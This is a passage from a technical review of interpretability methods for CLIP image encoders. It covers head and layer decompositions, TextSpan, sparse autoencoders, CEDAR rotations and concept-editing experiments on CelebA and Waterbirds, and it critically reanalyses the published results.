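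The CEM, for example, is one of the leaky models that Espinosa Zarlenga lists as responding well to corrections. In Saralajew and colleagues' audit, blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to lowered the CEM's score for that concept by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and a person looking at the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

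Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage is necessary when concepts are incomplete, and they disagree mainly about what to measure. He is right that forbidding leakage leaves only bad alternatives when a concept is missing. But a separate set of units labelled "other" is much less misleading than class information inside a score labelled "wing colour", because the reader knows that something is missing. He also sets aside the worry that leaked information may be a spurious shortcut, arguing that all neural networks have this problem. That's a fair defence of concept models, but finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to want an explanation.

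### Controls to ask for

Before anyone believes the explanations of a concept-based classifier, it should pass at least these controls:

1. **A meaningless vocabulary.** Train the same model with the same number of random strings and the same limit on weights per class. The drop in accuracy indicates how much the choice of concepts matters, and without a clear drop the names explain nothing.
2. **Prediction from the displayed scores.** Fit a new class layer to the scores that users see. If it does clearly worse than the full model, some of the prediction comes through a route that the explanation leaves out. A model with an openly unnamed part should report how much that part contributes to each prediction.
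3. **Human labels for each image.** Compare the scores with what people see in the individual photograph, since labels copied across a whole class reward recognising the class. It also helps to train a classifier on the human labels alone, as a rough guide to how accurate an honest bottleneck could be.
4. **Changes to the evidence.** Hide the wing, and the score for "wing colour" should fall by more than it does when something else is hidden.

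Passing one of these controls doesn't make up for failing another. On CUB, the bird concepts are relevant and their scores usually match the benchmark's labels, but many scores for belly concepts are based on the bird's head, which only the last control would reveal. Zero-shot methods such as EZPC need the last two controls most, because the first two can't detect whether concept names have been swapped.

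## Which concepts can be found inside the image encoder?

SpLiCE, Z-CBM and EZPC start from the finished image embedding and do not explain how the encoder produced it. Two other lines of research look further inside the encoder. One splits the embedding into contributions from the encoder's parts and describes those parts with text. The other trains a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's outputs and tries to name the autoencoder's units.

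### A sum over layers and heads

A vision transformer keeps one vector for each image patch and one for the extra token that becomes the image embedding. In each layer, attention mixes information across the vectors, and then a small network called an MLP processes each vector separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vectors, so the extra token's final vector is its starting value plus everything the layers have added to it.

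Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this to write the image embedding, before the model scales it to length 1, as

v = v₀ + Σₗ aₗ + Σₗ mₗ

where v₀ comes from the token's starting value, aₗ from the attention step of layer l, and mₗ from its MLP. Every term includes the encoder's final linear step, so it is a vector in the shared space and we can compare it with a text embedding.

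The attention terms split further, because each attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds up information from all the tokens:

aₗ = Σₕ Σᵢ c(l, h, i),  c(l, h, i) = α(l, h, i) · P · W(l, h) · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the vector of token i as it enters the layer, W(l, h) is a matrix that belongs to the head, and P is the final linear step. The attention weight α(l, h, i) sets how much token i counts, and the weights of one head sum to 1. Summing the terms over i gives the contribution of a head, while summing them over layers and heads gives the contribution of a position in the image.

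The margin of "dog" over "wolf" splits in the same way with no remainder, whereas SpLiCE's word lists leave one. Before the final linear step, however, the encoder normalises the vector with a mean and a standard deviation that depend on all the parts together. Gandelsman and colleagues take both numbers from the actual computation and treat them as fixed. The sum is then exact for that image, but it doesn't predict exactly what would happen if a head were missing.

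To find out which terms matter, they replaced some terms, each with its own average over ImageNet's validation images, and measured zero-shot accuracy. This replacement removes any information about the particular picture. They used OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP.

| Model | Original accuracy | All MLP terms replaced by averages |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 74.1% |
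| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 76.3% |

Replacing the attention terms of all but the last four layers also had little effect on accuracy, which fell sharply only when the last four were replaced as well.

The MLPs and early layers may still matter, because the experiment changes only what a layer adds directly to the embedding, while later layers still receive its original output. Suppose an early MLP adds 0.1 to the "dog" score directly, but its output also causes a late head to add 2. The decomposition attributes 0.1 to the MLP and 2 to the head, although the head would have added nothing without the MLP. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only direct effects. In a 2024 follow-up, they studied the indirect effects of single MLP neurons through later attention heads, but a full account would also have to cover longer paths.

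### Describing a head with text

The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 64 heads. To describe them, Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan, which looks for the descriptions that account for most of the variation in a head's output. It works as follows:

1. Collect the head's outputs for many images. Compute the text embeddings of a pool of candidate descriptions, and keep only the part of each that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
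2. Take the dot product of each description with every output, and choose the description whose dot products vary most across the images.
3. Remove the direction of that description from all the outputs and from the other descriptions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough descriptions.

Suppose a head's outputs vary in two directions, with a variance of 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. The candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.96, 0.28) and "round" at (0.6, 0.8). Their dot products with the outputs have variances of 4, 3.7 and 1.6, so TextSpan picks "red". Removing that direction leaves "crimson" at (0, 0.28) and "round" at (0, 0.8), with variances of 0.02 and 0.16. TextSpan therefore picks "round" next, even though "crimson" initially had a higher variance.

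Near-synonyms drop out this way, much as "puppy" did in SpLiCE. But "round" was chosen only for the part of it that is unrelated to "red", so later descriptions in a list are less reliable as names than the first. Variance also ignores sign, so a head can get the description "an image with dogs" partly because its output for some pictures points strongly away from that description.

The pool contained 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. Gandelsman and colleagues first asked it for general descriptions of images, then for more examples of patterns they had noticed in the results, such as colours and letters. The pool therefore had many sentences about colours and letters, which probably made the lists for colour and letter heads look more uniform.

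They also tested how much of the model's behaviour the descriptions capture. They reduced each head's output to the directions of its 60 descriptions and replaced all other terms with averages. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. This small drop is only weak evidence for the descriptions, because almost any 60 different sentences would cover most of the space in which a head's output varies. Each head in ViT-L/14 passes its information through only 64 numbers (the layer's 1,024 divided among 16 heads), so its output varies in about 64 directions at most. Stronger evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every size tested, from 10 to 60 descriptions per head.

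### Clear heads and mixed heads

Some of the lists have an obvious theme and others don't:

| Head | First descriptions | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | A semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval | Shapes |
| Layer 22, head 8 | The letters V, F and D | Letters |
| Layer 21, head 11 | The Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro | Places |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Six subjects, four people, the number 3 | Counting |
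| Layer 22, head 9 | Food, soap bubbles, a music performance | None |
| Layer 21, head 4 | Dogs, a bridge, the letter R | None |
| Layer 20, head 12 | Grainy old film, a detailed illustration, a beach sunset | None |

Image search supports some of the themes assigned to heads. Gandelsman and colleagues searched for the pictures most similar to a given one, using the output of one head at a time. For the same starting picture, a colour head returned black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned pictures of two objects.

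Mixed lists are common, however, especially in layer 20. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that this may be because the head has no coherent role, the pool lacks the right description, or several heads have a role only in combination. One property can also belong to several heads. In the published lists, colours dominate the first five descriptions of four different heads in layers 21 and 22, so looking at one head isn't enough to learn how CLIP represents "red".

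Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, found that components in other vision transformers, such as DeiT, DINO and Swin, also don't each have a single role. These models have no text encoder, so the method learns to map each component's contribution into CLIP's space and describes it there. Many components encoded the same property. In the larger models, individual components often didn't respond strongly to any property, but several together encoded one well. The method therefore scores how important each component is for each property.

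They also checked whether the mapping preserves the components' names. DeiT was trained to classify ImageNet, so its components can be described with its own class vectors as well as with CLIP's text embeddings. With the best mapping, a component's two top-ten lists shared 18.5% of their names on average. Some of the other names were near matches, but the low overlap is a good reason not to rely on the exact words.

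### Which part of the image?

The same sum can be grouped by position instead of by head. The dot products of each position's contribution with a text embedding then form a heatmap. Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class names to remove what the classes have in common.

The heatmaps classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the object. Grad-CAM, the best of the other methods on this measure, classified 70.3% correctly. Breaking down a head's contributions by image position can also help to check the name given to that head. For one head that responds to places, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to the match with the text "Photo taken in Paris, France".

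Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that the tokens in the sum are those that enter a component, not the original patches, so a position in these heatmaps doesn't correspond exactly to a piece of the image. In the last four layers of ViT-L/14, each token has been through about 20 rounds of attention and can contain information from anywhere in the image. A contribution at the dog's position could therefore partly depend on the grass around it. Good agreement with human outlines makes this less worrying for objects but doesn't rule it out.

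### Neurons and heads in ResNet-based CLIP

The decomposition by layers doesn't work for CLIP models built on a ResNet. A ResNet also adds the result of each block to what came before, but then sets all negative values to zero, so the final output isn't a simple sum over blocks. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) therefore analyses only the end of the network, where the last block produces a grid with one number per neuron at each position, and an attention step combines the grid into the image embedding.

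Heads alone are too coarse for RN50x16, the main model in the study. Its attention step has 48 heads, far fewer than the number of concepts CLIP has learned, so each head handles many concepts. The TextSpan descriptions of head 21 were "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", and those of head 35 were "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery". Neurons alone have a different problem, because each neuron's output passes through all 48 heads and each head sends it in a different direction.

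Bu and Gandelsman split the embedding by both at once:

v = Σₙ Σₕ s(n, h) · w(n, h),  s(n, h) = Σᵢ α(h, i) · z(i, n)

where z(i, n) is the value of neuron n at position i, α(h, i) is the attention weight of head h, and w(n, h) is a vector that is the same for all images. The picture only determines the number s(n, h).

For neuron 624, the three most important words were "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". When the neuron was paired with head 21, the description was mostly "butterfly", and the images with the largest contributions showed butterflies on clothing. The description left out the clothing because the pair's direction was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". To find such narrower concepts for six neurons, Bu and Gandelsman had ChatGPT compare the top images of pairs and neurons, then inspected some of the results themselves.

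One direction is enough to describe each pair, because w(n, h) is fixed and only its multiplier changes. Bu and Gandelsman report this as a finding, although it follows from the formula. When they replaced every pair's contribution with a multiple of one direction, accuracy stayed at 70.7%, whereas doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. Having a single direction helps in naming a pair, but that direction can still mix several concepts, and they found pairs that responded to unrelated images.

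Keeping a fixed 20% of the pairs, those with the largest contributions, and replacing the rest with averages lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. Some names also predicted what the images showed. In the Stanford Cars photographs, the contributions of the five pairs closest to "yellow" had a correlation of 0.85 with the presence of yellow cars, and the correlation for "convertible" was 0.71.

Their experiment on outlining objects used the pairs closest to a class name to locate that class in the picture. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 20.0% with 100 pairs and 26.2% with 20,000. If a few well-named pairs were responsible for a class like "dog", a short list should have worked best. The information needed to locate a class seems instead to be spread over thousands of pairs, most of which have names that match the class poorly.

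### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are the units that the designers of the network chose, and nothing guarantees that concepts line up with them. A sparse autoencoder learns new units from the embeddings. Its basic form has three parts:

a = ReLU(E(v − b))

v̂ = Da + b

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first line is the autoencoder's own encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b from the embedding v, multiplies by a matrix E and sets negative values to zero, which gives a vector a with one activation per unit. The decoder rebuilds the embedding by adding to b the columns of D, each multiplied by its unit's activation. Column dⱼ is the direction that unit j represents, and the columns together form a concept dictionary. As in SpLiCE, the loss penalises both reconstruction error and total activation, but here training also chooses the directions.

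The penalty shrinks the activations that remain, so many newer autoencoders use a TopK rule, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. With K = 2, activations of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so a complicated image can use more units than a simple one.

### Does each unit respond to one thing?

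A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure this by checking whether the images that activate a unit look alike. They rescale each unit's activations to lie between 0 and 1 and compute the cosine sₙₘ between the embeddings of images n and m, taken from a separate image model, DINOv2. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

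MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ, summed over all pairs n ≠ m

(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. A unit that is active on a few images would then score close to zero whatever they showed, so the published scores evidently come from the weighted average.)

In a test of the score against human judgement, 71 people compared a total of 1,000 pairs of units. For each pair, they saw the 16 images that most activated each unit and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. Their choices agreed with the score in about 56% of cases when the two units had nearly equal scores, and in more than 90% when the scores were far apart.

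The table gives results for the last layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 model, using an autoencoder limited to an average of 20 active units per image. Width is relative to the embedding's 768 dimensions.

| Units | Best score | Average score | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own coordinates | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Autoencoder, same width | 0.82 | 0.16 | 67% |
| 4 times as wide | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74% |
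| 16 times as wide | 0.91 | 0.19 | 78% |
| 64 times as wide | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78% |

Greater width raises the best score, but the average is highest at four times the original width and then falls. The worst score also falls, from 0.01 at the original width to −0.12. The perfect score at the greatest width probably doesn't show that the units are more interpretable, because both extremes are easier to reach when a unit is active on only a couple of images, which may happen to be near-duplicates or completely unrelated.

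Sparsity has a clearer effect. Allowing fewer active units per image makes the units cleaner on average but leaves out more of what CLIP encodes. With one active unit, the average score was 0.37 and the autoencoder captured 31% of the variation in the embeddings. With 10 active units, the figures were 0.19 and 61%, and with 50 they were 0.07 and 75%.

These autoencoders used a nested design, often called Matryoshka. Training requires the first few units to rebuild the embedding as well as possible alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. Compared with plain BatchTopK at the same width, the nested design mostly gave higher scores but captured up to about 3 percentage points less of the variation.

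The design of the comparison with CLIP's own coordinates favours the autoencoder. A coordinate of the embedding is almost never zero, so after rescaling, most images have a middling activation. If a coordinate has an activation of 1 for 10 pictures of koalas and 0.5 for 990 other pictures, the 45 pairs of koala pictures make up only 0.035% of the total weight. The score is then almost exactly the average similarity of random images, even though the top ten pictures are all koalas. An autoencoder unit with the same top ten and zero activation for the other pictures would get a very high score.

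This may be why CLIP's coordinates all have nearly the same score, 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The published examples of top images suggest that the autoencoder's units are more focused, but the jump in score from 0.01 to 0.82 partly measures how often a unit is zero.

Pach and colleagues also tested whether different units respond to different images. Among 12,278 units, only about 0.02% of pairs shared any of their top 16 images. Exact duplicates are therefore unlikely, but some units could still have the same meaning. ImageNet has over a thousand training images for most classes, so two koala units could easily have different top images.

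### A hierarchical variant

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the Matryoshka idea differently. Their autoencoder rebuilds each embedding several times, first from its 64 largest activations, then from larger and larger sets, up to all 6,144 units. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors:

loss = Σᵢ αᵢ ‖v − v̂ᵢ‖²

where v̂ᵢ is the version rebuilt with the i-th limit. Setting all αᵢ to 1 treats the limits equally, and giving the smallest limits the largest αᵢ favours sparse solutions. Pach and colleagues' version always puts the same units in the smallest group. Here the smallest group consists of whichever units are most active for the image, so the order of importance can change from one picture to the next.

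After training, Zaigrajew and colleagues drop the limits and keep every positive activation. The version that favours sparsity rebuilt ImageNet embeddings almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.997 to the originals. About 83% of its 6,144 activations were zero, which still leaves about 1,050 active units per image. That is more than the 768 numbers in the embedding itself, and too many for a person to read in full. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that low activations help rebuild the embedding accurately but carry little meaning, which would make the few largest activations the ones to read.

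### Finding names for units

A learned unit starts without a name. The usual solution would be for a person or a language model to look at its top images, but CLIP's text encoder offers a cheaper one that needs no training. Each unit has a direction dⱼ in the shared space, so it can take the name of the word whose text embedding tᵥ is closest:

name(j) = the word w with the highest cos(dⱼ, t_w)

Some word is always the closest to a unit, even if none fits. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who took their single words from SpLiCE's vocabulary, therefore accept a name only if it passes three checks. Its cosine similarity must be above 0.42 and more than twice that of the second-best word, and each unit can have only one concept, so "bird" and "birdie" can't both name the same unit.

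Their sparsity-favouring model had 140 units with a valid name out of 6,144, or 2.3%. One of them was "smile", with a cosine of 0.59, and the images and captions that activated it most did contain smiles. The numbers for some of the other autoencoders in the same study were:

| Autoencoder | 6,144 units | 12,288 units | 24,576 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, favouring sparsity | 140 | 132 | 121 |
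| Hierarchical, equal weights | 125 | 128 | 98 |
| TopK, K = 64 | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| ReLU with a weak penalty | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Making the dictionary four times as large didn't produce more named units in any of these models. Even in the best case, the TopK model with 6,144 units had no valid name for 96% of them.

The unnamed units may still be meaningful. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a unit that responded only to blue could fail the second check because several words fit it equally well. No single word would fit a unit for butterflies on clothing. The directions are also not ideal for comparison with text, because the autoencoder learned them from images. It missed 0.7% of the variation in ImageNet embeddings and 6% of the variation in caption embeddings.

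The limit of 0.42 is also somewhat arbitrary. The autoencoder subtracts its offset b from every embedding, so it would seem consistent to subtract b from the word embeddings too. When Zaigrajew and colleagues did this, the highest cosines were only about 0.15 to 0.2, so no unit would have reached the limit. They chose not to subtract b from the word embeddings because the resulting values agreed better with their manual checks. More than 95% of concepts had the same best unit either way, but the choice changes how good each match appears and therefore how many names count as valid.

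### Rotating the embedding instead

A wider dictionary may not be necessary. Rotating all the embeddings leaves CLIP's loss unchanged, so its original coordinates have no particular reason to match concepts. Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, look for a rotation with coordinates that are easier to interpret. Their method, CEDAR, subtracts the average embedding b, applies a rotation U, keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, and rotates back:

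v̂ = U⁻¹ · topₖ(U(v − b)) + b

Training chooses the rotation U that makes v̂ as close to v as possible. The rotation affects how much is lost when only some coordinates are kept. For example, keeping one coordinate of the vector (0.71, 0.71) loses half of its squared length, but a 45-degree rotation can turn the vector into (1, 0), and keeping the first coordinate then loses nothing. Training starts with all coordinates, gradually reduces the number kept, k, to 10, and then varies k at random between 1 and 19. Each of the 768 new axes is named after the closest word, as with an autoencoder's units.

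Kubaty and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with a CLIP ViT-L/14 model by removing small activations until each method missed the same share of the variation. With 25% missing, CEDAR needed an average of 11.5 active coordinates per image, the hierarchical autoencoder 8.1 and BatchTopK 4.2. With 35% missing, the numbers were 2.7, 3.4 and 1.6. So a handful of units can capture most of an embedding, and the hierarchical autoencoder uses its other thousand or so units to capture the rest. CEDAR did surprisingly well for a method that adds no directions. BatchTopK was the sparsest in both cases, but it had 6,144 directions to choose from, eight times as many as CEDAR.

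Kubaty and colleagues recognise that restricting CEDAR to rotations of the original space limits what it can express. The axes of a rotation are at right angles to each other, so two concepts with similar directions, such as "dog" and "puppy", can't each have an exact axis. CEDAR's coordinates can also be negative, whereas an autoencoder's activations can't. An axis named "lure" has images of fishing at its positive end, but an image far out at the negative end would also activate it, and "lure" wouldn't describe that image. The negative end has no obvious name either, because CLIP doesn't put opposites in opposite directions, as the SpLiCE experiments with antonyms showed.

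In a user study, 23 people compared lists of five concepts for eight images and tended to prefer CEDAR's lists to the hierarchical autoencoder's. In a second study, 22 people selected more of CEDAR's concepts as relevant. Both studies used embeddings from CoCa, a related image-text model, instead of CLIP. Participants answered questions about the picture, not the model, so both studies have the same limitation as SpLiCE's user study.

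### Would a second training run find the same units?

Kubaty and colleagues criticise autoencoders because their representations are "not unique", but they don't test this. Repeated runs in *Beyond SAEs* support the criticism, since only about 4,000 of the 12,288 vectors in a standard autoencoder's dictionary for CLIP reappeared. A list of 140 named units could therefore change in a new run, even with the same CLIP model and training images. CEDAR may have a similar problem, because its training could settle on different rotations from different starting points. The comparison with autoencoders doesn't include repeated runs.

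Heads, by contrast, are parts of the trained CLIP model, so they stay the same however often someone repeats the analysis. Only their descriptions can change, for example with a different pool of sentences. For learned units, it would help to train the dictionary several times and report a concept such as "smile" only if a unit with nearly the same direction appears in most of the runs. This would remove units that appear by chance in a single run, but a unit that passed could still have little effect on which label CLIP chooses.

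## Does editing a concept change the model as intended?

Editing a concept directly tests whether that concept affects the labels CLIP chooses. If a direction represents glasses and CLIP uses it, removing it should make CLIP worse at recognising glasses and change little else.

### What each edit changes

A SpLiCE edit sets the weight of a word such as "glasses" to zero and rebuilds the embedding from the other words. Even before the edit, the rebuilt embedding differs from CLIP's own because it lacks everything the word list missed. Related words also cause errors. If "sunglasses" is on the image's list too, it keeps its weight and still expresses much of what "glasses" did. Deleting "glasses" from the dictionary and solving again would make this worse, since "sunglasses" could take over the weight of "glasses", as "puppy" did when "dog" was missing.

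Gandelsman and colleagues ablate an attention head by replacing its direct contribution to the image embedding with its average over many images, as in their accuracy tests. They leave the rest unchanged, so nothing has to be rebuilt. But the edit is imprecise. Ablating a head that responds to places also removes whatever else the head contributes, and other heads may contribute information about places too. Information about the background can still reach the embedding indirectly, through later layers.

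There are two ways to edit an autoencoder unit. One is to set its activation aⱼ to a new value s and use the decoder's output as the new embedding, which then includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The other is to decode before and after the change and add only the difference to the original embedding. The offset and all the other units cancel, which leaves

v′ = v + (s − aⱼ) dⱼ

where dⱼ is the unit's direction.

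Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, measured how much accuracy the first way loses before any unit is edited. Replacing the output of CLIP's last layer with the autoencoder's copy lowered the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 model from 61.1% to 58.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 56.6% to 36.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The drop on Tiny-ImageNet would hide the effect of most edits. Adding only the difference avoids this loss. However, when the edit happens in an earlier layer, the remaining layers process the altered vector, so the final embedding may not move in the intended direction.

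### Removing glasses from faces

In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues tested SpLiCE's edit on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, then measured how accurately a zero-shot classifier and a linear probe trained on the word weights recognised glasses and predicted the gender label.

| | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original embeddings | 0.98 | 0.91 |
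| Zero-shot, rebuilt embeddings | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, after the edit | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe, after the edit | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The edit clearly affects glasses more than gender. Bhalla and colleagues call it surgical, which fits the zero-shot result better than the probe result. The gender probe's accuracy fell by four points. If men and women in the photographs wear glasses at different rates, the probe may have used the glasses words to predict gender.

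We need to know what guessing would score to judge whether 0.69 means that the information is gone. That depends on the share of faces with glasses, which Bhalla and colleagues don't give. Guessing would score 0.5 if half the people wore glasses, but if only 7% did, always answering "no glasses" would score 0.93, better than the original CLIP.

A face with neither word on its list keeps the same rebuilt embedding after the edit, so the whole 19-point fall must come from faces that had at least one of the words. Removing those words should push the answer towards "no glasses", which is a mistake only if the person wears glasses. So at least 19% of the test faces probably have glasses, in which case always answering "no glasses" would score at most 0.81.

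To see what 0.69 could mean, suppose the rebuilt embeddings gave the right answer for 88% of people with glasses and 88% of people without. After the edit, the answers would be as follows:

| Share of people with glasses | Score for always answering "no glasses" | People with glasses labelled "glasses" | People without glasses labelled "glasses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 12% | 12% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 25% | 12% |
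| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 12% |

An accuracy of 0.69 is compatible with both a complete edit and a partial one, depending on what share of the people in the test set wear glasses. If 25% do, the model's answers would no longer depend on whether a person wears glasses. If half do, the model would still recognise half of the people who wear them.

The embedding might still contain information about glasses even if the answers contained none. The old probe relied on two words, and the edit removed them. A new probe trained on the edited lists could use other words associated with glasses. Bhalla and colleagues don't report training a new probe, so their result shows that the existing classifiers depended on the two words, but not that the edit erased information about glasses from the embedding.

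### Birds on the wrong background

Editing is more useful on the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A model that relies on the background will misclassify a water bird in a forest. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues read the text descriptions of the attention heads, marked those that seemed to respond to geographical locations or to the kind of place in the image, and ablated all of them. They trained nothing. Their appendix gives the zero-shot accuracy of three models before and after the edit, in percent:

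| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Water birds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Land birds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Land birds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for ViT-L/14. It rose less for the other two models, from 45.6% to 57.5% and from 37.2% to 43.3%.

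The full table is more convincing than the result for the worst group alone. All three models improved on both land birds on water and water birds on land, whereas an edit that only made them answer "land bird" more often would have helped the first group and hurt the second. Results for water birds on water got worse, which makes sense if the water had been helping the model to recognise them. The edit therefore seems to have reduced the influence of the background, but not removed it. In ViT-L/14, land birds did 47 points worse on water than on land before the edit and 22 points worse afterwards.

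Bhalla and colleagues tried the same task with a linear probe on SpLiCE's word weights. They removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on water birds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, and accuracy on land birds on land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. They report only these two groups. Removing words that count towards "land bird" pushes the answers towards "water bird", so it would have been useful to check land birds on water too.

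Researchers have continued to use this test with other methods. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) breaks ViT-B/32 embeddings into 50 learned concepts and removes those that match descriptions of the background. It compares the original, rebuilt and edited embeddings, which can separate the effect of rebuilding from the effect of the edit. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved by 22.6%. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%, which is still poor. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) edits CLIP's weights instead. It splits the weights into directions, each with a strength, then names the directions and sets the strengths of background directions to zero.

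### Turning autoencoder units up or down

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, asked how many units change CLIP's output in a specific way. They trained autoencoders on every layer of a ViT-B/32 model, with 49,152 units each. To test a unit, they set its activation to a fixed strength at every image patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities over a list of 5,000 words changed. The unit's steerability is

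S = average over images of Σ_w (P′(w) − P(w))²

where P(w) and P′(w) are the probabilities of word w before and after the change. If a unit moves nearly all the probability to one word, S is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten words, S is about 0.1, the value Joseph and colleagues chose as their threshold.

In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of the units passed. Of the 12,000 units tested in the last layer, 1,322 were steerable, and about 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word. A "dragon" unit did this, while an "apache" unit spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". The measure doesn't depend on whether the words are related, so a unit that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would also get a high score.

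Joseph and colleagues obtained these numbers at an extreme strength of 150, beyond which nothing changed. In the last layer, the added vector presumably outweighs everything the picture contributed, so S mostly measures whether a few words lie close to the unit's direction. It gives little information about what the unit does at its usual strength.

They also report that the autoencoder's units gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the layer's own coordinates. Both numbers come from 25% samples, which contained roughly 12,000 units but only 192 coordinates. The coordinates gave access to more words per item tested, so the autoencoder's advantage here comes from having 64 times as many units as the layer has coordinates.

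The more practical experiments set units to zero. On CelebA, the task was to predict the gender label without being misled by blond hair. Joseph and colleagues compared images with and without blond hair, selected the units that were more active on average for blond hair, and set those to zero. They chose the selection threshold on validation images in two ways. In the strict version, they sought the best overall and worst-group accuracy. In the relaxed version, they accepted a drop of up to 4% in other groups to improve accuracy in the worst one.

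| Worst-group accuracy | Before | Strict version, best layer | Relaxed version, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

The published CelebA percentages all fit a test set of 720 images with 180 in each group. If that is right, the strict version classified six more images correctly in the worst group, and the relaxed version 16 more. A gain of six images is small for the best result out of nearly 60 combinations of layer and autoencoder. But none of the strict edits lowered worst-group accuracy, so the effect is probably positive.

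The Waterbirds results are weak. Even after the best edit, the model misclassifies most birds in the worst group, which is worse than random guessing. The summary table also makes the strict version look better than it is. For layer 2, it combines the worst-group accuracy of one autoencoder (24.6%) with the overall accuracy of another (72.0%). The second autoencoder had lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.7%. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers and local details such as hair in later ones. That's plausible, but two datasets are not enough to establish it.

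The edit worked better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on an image. Turning off 495 units, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 points. An existing defence that adds a learned token to the class names did slightly better on two of the three sets, and combining the two methods worked at least as well as either alone on all three.

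A gain in accuracy is not always evidence about concepts, as the main method in *Beyond Interpretability* illustrates. Chatzoudis and colleagues amplify all of an image's active units together and add the difference to the original embedding. In the notation used above for autoencoders, the result is

v + α · Da = v + α(v̂ − b)

where α sets the strength. If the autoencoder rebuilds the embedding well, v̂ is close to v, and the edit just pushes the image away from the average embedding b. Chatzoudis and colleagues derive this themselves. It improved zero-shot accuracy on all nine of their datasets when they trained the autoencoder on images from the same dataset, by up to 4.1 points. But any other dictionary that rebuilt the embeddings equally well would give almost the same edit, whatever its units meant.

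The edit can lower accuracy when the autoencoder fits badly. When Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one autoencoder on three datasets together, its reconstruction error on the CUB bird photographs was nearly twice the variation in the embeddings, and the edit lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy by 3 points. They therefore skip the edit for images with a large reconstruction error.

### What makes an edit convincing?

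A good edit must change its target and leave other things mostly unchanged. It should also have a larger effect than a control edit of equal size, because almost any large change to an embedding will alter some predictions.

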